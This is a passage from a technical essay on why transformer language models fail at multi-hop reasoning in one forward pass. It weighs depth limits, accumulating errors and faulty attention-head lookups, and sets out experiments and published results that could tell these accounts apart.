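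All the models could find a single fact, scoring at least 99% when five sentences gave five birth years and the question asked for one of them. Knowledge stored in the wrong layers can't explain the two-hop failures either, because all the facts were in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter transformers had 32 layers, while the pointer construction needs only three for two hops.

Much smaller networks can learn this kind of task from suitable examples. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and at most 12 layers quickly became almost perfect at following several links in a prompt. That network had small extra layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens, but adding the same layers to the large models didn't make them reliable at two hops. Allen-Zhu concludes that whether a model can learn a solution through training matters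 far more than whether its architecture can represent one, and recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining.

These results apply to models straight after pretraining. The much larger DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models that Detkov and colleagues tested had no difficulty with two hops when the facts were in the prompt. They differ from the pretrained models in size, depth and later training, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the better results. Greenblatt's comparison of GPT-4 with Gemini 3 Pro has the same problem, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published how many layers its model has.

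### Whether models use the layers they have

A model might also fail because it learned to use only some of its layers for reasoning. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how the computations in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the model's computations at later tokens. Those layers mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next token instead of producing results for later layers to use.

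The researchers then tested whether harder questions make more use of the upper layers. They gave each layer *l* an importance *e*, according to how much skipping it affected later computation, and calculated a weighted average:

depth score = Σ(l × e_l) / Σ e_l

In a four-layer model with layer importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. The measured score stayed about the same however many hops a question had and however difficult a maths problem was. If a model had relied more on its upper layers for long chains, its score would have been higher on them.

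The evidence is limited, with only 20 examples at each level. The score could also stay flat because the model used shortcuts or failed on the longer questions, and an average over 80 layers may miss a few heads that perform an extra hop. Still, the evidence suggests that adding layers won't necessarily let a model follow more hops. When Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model may spread similar work over more layers.

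Training seems to be at least partly responsible. Transformers trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers for later steps, at least in the four examples the researchers examined. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on such problems mostly didn't have this effect. A pretrained model may therefore behave like a much shallower one, and run out of usable layers on a question that the same architecture could learn to answer.

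## Which observations would separate the accounts

All three accounts predict that accuracy will fall as questions get longer, so a falling curve can't tell them apart. A longer question usually increases three quantities together:

- *N*, the number of lookups
- *D*, the length of the longest chain in which each lookup needs the result of the one before
- *m*, the number of times the question uses one particular unreliable lookup

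On the error-accumulation account, accuracy depends on the number of lookups, *N*, and equals (1 − ε)^N if each lookup fails independently with probability ε. On the localised-lookup account, accuracy is roughly (1 − q)^m, where *q* is the failure rate of the unreliable lookup, *m* is the number of times it is used, and the other lookups rarely fail. On the depth-limit account, accuracy stays high until the number of hops, *D*, exceeds what the layers can handle, then drops to guessing level. Averaging over questions that need different numbers of layers per hop makes even this drop look gradual.

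### Two causes with the same curve

Suppose one model fails each lookup at random 3% of the time. Another always fails to look up the same 3% of facts inside a longer question, perhaps because it stores them in layers that later lookups can't use, but it looks up the rest correctly. If a researcher picks the facts for each question at random, both models answer 0.97ⁿ of the *n*-step questions correctly. That is 78% at 8 steps, 61% at 16 and 38% at 32, so asking more questions would not separate their accuracy curves.

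Asking the same questions again does separate them. The table shows what to expect if each model answers 1,000 sixteen-step questions ten times.

| | 3% random error per step | 3% of facts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 61% | 61% |
| Right all ten times | 8 questions | 614 questions |
| Wrong all ten times | 0 questions | 386 questions |
| Right some of the time | 992 questions | 0 questions |

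Repeating a question can separate the accounts only if the model samples its tokens. Many evaluations make it choose the most likely token every time, so a repeat gives the same answer whatever the cause. In that case, the researcher can put the same facts into new chains and check whether every question containing a particular fact fails.

Repeated trials show whether a model fails a question randomly or consistently, but not quite whether the cause is diffuse or local. A depth limit also makes the model fail the same question every time, while a faulty head may change which of two nearly tied names the model picks on each attempt.

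Majority voting helps identify a shortage of serial steps. A vote over many attempts should recover the right answer if errors are random and that answer is the most common one, but more attempts won't help if every attempt is too short for the computation. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems of this second kind, which ask whether points in a network are connected. On these problems, one long chain of thought can have an exponential advantage over a vote among many short ones.

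### Falling accuracy on clinical records

A falling curve is hard to interpret, as a study of medical questions shows. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested models on 301 questions that clinicians wrote about patients' records. A one-hop question asks for a single fact, such as the patient's current allergies, while a four-hop question requires information from at least four parts of the record.

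| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 34.2% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 23.5% |

Basu describes the decline as consistent with the theorems on transformer limits but acknowledges that they don't strictly imply it. If depth were the problem, written reasoning should have helped most on the four-hop questions, but it added 3.6 percentage points at one hop and 2.0 at four. Neither a larger reasoning budget nor explicit instructions to work in steps made the decline significantly less steep. With fewer than 50 questions each at two and three hops, the study could have missed a small effect.

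Claude wrote more on the harder questions, averaging about 70 tokens of reasoning at one hop and 136 at four. Basu takes this as a sign that deeper questions need more serial computation, but a longer problem gives a model more to write about whichever account is correct. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports a similar rise on competition maths, from 558 tokens for one-step problems to 839 for problems with seven or more steps, and there the written reasoning helped greatly. In Basu's study, wrong answers used more reasoning than right ones even at the same number of hops.

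Accumulated errors don't explain the results well either. If Claude got each step right 30.6% of the time, as it did on one-hop questions, it would get four independent steps right less than 1% of the time, far below the actual 17.6%. Something that already affects one-hop questions must cause many of the failures.

Failed lookups are a plausible explanation. The most common error was an omission, in which the model gave no relevant answer. Omissions made up 52% of Claude's one-hop responses without extended thinking and 73% of its four-hop responses. It had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion in only about 4% of the four-hop responses. Basu gave the models only about the first 8,000 characters of each record, but the decline remained when the excerpts were four times as long. Two systems that searched the record for relevant passages didn't significantly flatten the decline either.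 The models may therefore have overlooked information that was in front of them, although the error labels can't show whether particular attention heads were responsible.

The hop counts also combine different kinds of difficulty. One four-hop example is to summarize all specialist consultations and flag unresolved recommendations. That takes many lookups, but few depend on one another, so *N* rises much more than *D*.

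### What each account predicts

Separating the accounts requires changing one quantity while holding the others still. The table gives the predictions for the simplest version of each account.

| Observation | Depth limit | Error accumulation | Localised lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questions | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if they use the faulty lookup more often |
| The same question, repeated | Fails every time | Fails on some attempts | Either pattern |
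| Longer chain, same number of lookups | Falls once the chain is too long | No change | No change if the faulty lookup appears equally often |
| More lookups, same chain length | No change | Falls steadily | Falls only if the added lookups include the faulty one |
| Same facts, reordered to need more layers | Falls | No change | No change |
| More layers, otherwise the same model | A sharp drop moves to longer chains | Smooth decline, with no drop that moves | Little change |
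| Repair of one head | Recovers few answers | Recovers few answers unless that head causes errors at many steps | Recovers most lost answers, far more than the comparison repairs |
| Correct bridge entity supplied at different layers | Stops helping earlier when more hops remain | Removes only the errors of the hop it replaces | Helps until the next lookup begins, or never if that lookup is the faulty one |

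### Chain length and number of lookups

A researcher can keep *N* fixed by arranging twelve facts as one chain of twelve, two chains of six, three chains of four, or twelve separate lookups. Every arrangement uses each type of fact equally often. The model must answer immediately, for example by giving the number of chains that end in a capital city.

With a 3% error rate per lookup, the error-accumulation account predicts that a model will get all twelve lookups right about 69% of the time, however they are arranged into chains. A model limited to four dependent hops would instead do well on three chains of four and fail on two chains of six.

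The reverse experiment keeps every chain at three hops and adds chains. If errors accumulate, the chance that every lookup is correct should fall from 91% with one chain to 83% with two, 76% with three and 69% with four. If depth is the limit, adding chains should make no difference. To test the localised-lookup account, the researcher would run one version in which every added chain uses the suspect lookup and another in which none does.

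The main confound is the final count, because counting twelve results is harder than reporting one. A researcher could measure that difficulty separately by giving the model the end points of the chains and asking only for the count. The count can also be correct because two mistakes cancel, so the researcher should compare scores with a prediction that allows for this.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, ran part of this test on sixteen open models. Their prompts contained rules such as "If X₀ then X₁", a starting fact and a question about the end of the chain. In one phase, they lengthened the chain from 1 to 128 rules. In another, they kept it at four rules and added up to 128 irrelevant ones. Most models stayed close to perfect even on the longest chains, which seems to rule out both a low depth limit and frequent slips.

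But the correct answer in both phases was always "True", so a model that wrote "True" every time would have scored 100%. In a third phase, one premise contradicted the chain and the correct label was "Indeterminate". The instruction-tuned models scored essentially zero. A habit of answering "True" would produce this result, although the prompt never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions.

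The experiment also didn't fully separate chain length from the number of lookups, because longer chains required more lookups and the irrelevant rules added only text to ignore. Some of the models could reason in writing before answering, so their scores are weak evidence about what a single forward pass can do. Adding broken chains, whose end doesn't follow from the starting fact, would at least make the right answer depend on the rules.

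### The same facts in a different order

Reordering the facts in a prompt leaves *N*, *D* and *m* unchanged, but because of the causal mask it can change how many layers a decoder needs. Of the three accounts, only the depth limit predicts that reordering will affect performance.

Position bias is the obvious confound when reordering a prompt. Zhang and colleagues placed two relevant documents among eighteen and found that accuracy on Wikipedia questions differed by an average of 8.31 points between sections of the prompt and by 1.87 points within a section. If reordering moves a needed fact into a section the model uses less well, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to depth.

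A researcher can largely control for a model's preference for some places by keeping the needed facts in the same set of places and changing only which fact goes where. On a four-hop question, the model must then read the same four places whatever the order, so the preference affects accuracy about equally each time. The remaining confound is that some orders may be more familiar from ordinary text.

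Tian and colleagues have run this test in full on a three-layer network. Its accuracy on four-step problems depended heavily on the order of the facts. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because the natural order, from first fact to fourth, was one of the unfavourable ones. The network also scored perfectly on three-step problems, which suggests that it had no general difficulty finding facts.

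Doing the same with a large pretrained model is harder. In theory, it can handle far more hops than any real question requires, so the researcher would first have to find out how many its trained layers handle in practice, then choose orders that fall on either side of that practical limit.

Another test is to remove the restriction that makes order matter, which is that each position can attend only to earlier ones. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small models to judge whether a statement follows from a set of rules such as "A and B imply C", and lifted this restriction within the problem text in some versions. On problems of up to six steps, lifting it raised the accuracy of immediate answers by an average of 8.4 points, with an uncertainty of 7.1. The depth-limit account predicts a smaller gain when the model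 writes out its steps. The gain there was 6.0 points, with an uncertainty of 4.9, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a finished chain of thought lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points. We would expect this under the depth-limit account, because the model no longer has to work out the intermediate results. The finding supports that account only weakly, though, because a model that merely found the answer in the chain would do just as well.

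### A limit that moves with the number of layers

If models fail because they run out of layers, accuracy should stay high up to some number of hops and then drop sharply, and the drop should come at longer chains in deeper models. Testing this requires models that differ only in depth, with the same width, training data and training procedure.

Vompa and Tammet came closest to this with ordinary transformers. They trained models with 8 to 128 layers on the same amount of data. As depth increased, immediate answers became as good as those from chain of thought on problems of up to six steps, the longest in training, but chain of thought remained better on longer problems.

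Depth clearly helped, but the results don't look like a limit of one step per layer, because adding layers beyond eight still helped with only six steps. Each step may take several layers, in which case the smaller models had too few. Or the extra layers may repeat and correct the same step, making it more reliable. Vompa and Tammet suggest something like this when they describe the deeper models as spreading a single deduction over several layers. The second possibility belongs to the error-accumulation account, even though the remedy is more depth.

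The test's main confound is that deeper models also have more parameters. Vompa and Tammet tested one form of extra capacity, in the feed-forward sublayers that process each position separately, and found no consistent benefit. Questions about remembered facts add another problem, because extra layers can hold extra copies of the facts. Putting all the facts in the prompt avoids this.

Running a looped model for more loops adds depth without adding parameters. *SanSi* (2026) tests one on chains of people who each say that another is lying or telling the truth. The model's accuracy was at least 75% at every chain length up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks also followed longer chains when run for more loops at test time.

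These results are what a depth limit predicts, but a cut-off of 75% can't establish one. Suppose each step has a chance ε of reversing the answer and a second mistake reverses it back. Accuracy after *k* steps is then

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^k

and it reaches 75% at 3, 6 and 11 steps if ε is about 10%, 5% and 3%. Extra loops that made each step more reliable would therefore produce the same three numbers. The full curves would separate the possibilities. At an error rate of 3% per step, accuracy should slide from 97% at one step to about 87% at five and 75% at eleven, whereas a true limit would keep it near 100% for most of that range.

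In these problems, longer chains of dependent steps also came with more irrelevant steps to ignore.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested recurrent models on chains of family relationships. At each chain length, accuracy rose with the number of passes and then levelled off, and it was lower overall on longer chains. A shortage of serial steps and some other source of error may both contribute. If accuracy takes more passes to level off on longer chains, that suggests a shortage of serial steps. If it levels off at a lower value on longer chains, the remaining errors need another explanation, because more passes don't remove them.

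Yao and colleagues report that ordinary transformers that recall facts from memory need a number of layers that grows in proportion to the number of hops. But their experiments stop at four hops, and a shallow network may fail because it had too little training rather than too few layers.

### One repaired head against other repairs

To test the localised-lookup account, a researcher would use one set of errors to choose a head and another to test the repair. Without the second set, a head whose removal corrects errors by chance could be mistaken for their cause. Suppose removing any head has an independent 5% chance of correcting any given error, because many errors are near-ties. In a model with 784 heads, there is about a 55% chance that at least one head's removal would correct four or more of the first ten errors. Removing the same head would correct only about five of 100 new errors.

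Repairing randomly chosen heads shows whether almost any disturbance would correct the answer. The researcher should also try adding a vector that favours the right answer at the same position. This vector should be no larger than the change made by the head repair, since a strong enough push towards the right answer will always succeed. If adding the vector works as well as the repair, the model may already have been close to the right answer, and the head need not have caused the mistake.

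Li and colleagues have run part of this test, using fresh errors and comparing their chosen heads with random ones. But their selector could choose different heads for each error, so the gains don't measure what one fixed head can do. They also didn't include a matched boost.

They did compare their method with DoLa, a general decoding method that adjusts a model's output without singling out any head. On the coin task, where the evidence for faulty heads is most detailed, DoLa raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48.3% to 58.1%, most of the way to the 60.4% that the head selector achieved. Much of the improvement on that task may therefore come from cases where the correct answer was already a close second. On multiplication, however, DoLa lowered the same model's accuracy from 43.0% to 38.5%, while removing heads raised it to 48.2%. Averaged over the seven tasks, DoLa raised this model's accuracy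 by less than a point and lowered accuracy for the other three models.

Repairing one head could correct the answer even if the failure comes from several earlier problems, as long as they all affect the answer through that head. To check, the researcher can copy the head's output, and separately its inputs, from a matching correct run. If the head receives the right information but mishandles it, copying the output should correct the answer, and copying the inputs alone should not.

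### Supplying the bridge entity at different layers

The last test supplies the correct result of the first hop, called the bridge entity, at different layers. The depth-limit account's most distinctive prediction is that the bridge entity must arrive earlier when more hops remain. Suppose a 32-layer model needs eight layers for each lookup. The bridge entity should then help if it arrives by layer 24 when one hop remains, by layer 16 when two remain, and by layer 8 when three remain.

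If the head that should have retrieved the bridge entity is at fault, supplying the entity at any layer up to the one where the next lookup begins will help, however many hops follow. If the next lookup is the faulty one, supplying the entity won't help at any layer. On the error-accumulation account, the gain is small because the other steps can still fail. If each lookup fails 3% of the time, supplying the result of one of four lookups would raise accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

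The location of stored facts is the main confound. The bridge entity may stop helping after layer 16, even though 16 layers remain, because the model stores the next fact in layer 17. To check this, a researcher can repeat the test with the facts in the prompt, where attention can reach them at any layer. If the entity now helps when it arrives later, where the facts were stored was at least part of the problem.

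The form of the supplied entity matters too, because a model can represent the right name in a way the next lookup can't use. Copying a vector from a question the model answered correctly is safer than making one from the name alone.

The researcher should also confirm that the model uses the bridge entity at all. If the model gets the answer partly from the wording of the question, as Liu and colleagues propose, supplying the entity might not help, even if it arrived early enough. To check this, the researcher could replace the entity with a different one in questions the model answers correctly and see whether the answer changes to match.

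Several experiments come close. Sakarvadia and colleagues added the name of the bridge entity inside GPT-2, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted intermediate states at different layers of Vicuna. Both used two-hop questions, so they can't show whether the last layer at which an insertion helps changes when more hops remain. Back-patching varies the layer, but it copies the model's own hidden state, which may not contain the correct entity.

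Yao and colleagues followed several hops by swapping internal states between questions in a network that already answered four-hop questions well. Their results show where that network uses each entity, but Yao and colleagues did not supply missing entities in questions it got wrong.

### When depth pressure causes a local failure

Even perfectly run tests may give mixed results, because a shortage of layers can make one particular lookup unreliable. The failure would then occur at that lookup even though its cause was spread across the model. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that longer problems intensify competition between heads, but they attribute the pressure to longer inputs and more intermediate results, not to a shortage of layers.

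Suppose a model answers a four-hop question in one pass. The first three lookups each fail 1% of the time. The last one starts so late that its heads receive a poorly formed entity, and it fails 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 58%. Repairing the last lookup completely raises accuracy to 97%, and adding enough layers to cut that lookup's failure rate to 1% raises it to 96%.

| | Original number of layers | More layers |
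|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58% | 96% |
| Last lookup repaired | 97% | 97% |

Repairing the lookup and adding layers both prevent the errors, so a researcher who tried only the repair would conclude that the fault was local, while one who tried only the extra layers would blame limited depth.

Adding layers and repairing the lookup, separately and together, would show how depth and the faulty lookup are related. If the lookup were faulty for reasons unrelated to depth, extra layers would leave accuracy at 58% and only the repair would help. If the model had too few layers throughout, repairing one lookup would help little. If the lookup fails because the model has too few layers, either change should be enough, and making both should add almost nothing. In that case, the repair should also help much more on long chains than on short ones with the same number of lookups.

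Some observations already fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues compared a model's internal states on multi-hop questions with its states on the separate single-hop questions. The similarity differed between questions the model answered correctly and those it missed, and this difference grew with the number of hops. So the same fact may become harder to recall the later it comes in a chain. This is only a correlation, and a model failing for another reason might show it too.

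The combined test would be awkward to run on ordinary transformers, because a deeper model trained from scratch may perform the lookup with different heads, which the researcher would have to find. In a looped network, the same heads run on every pass, so the researcher could add passes and repair a head without changing any other weights.
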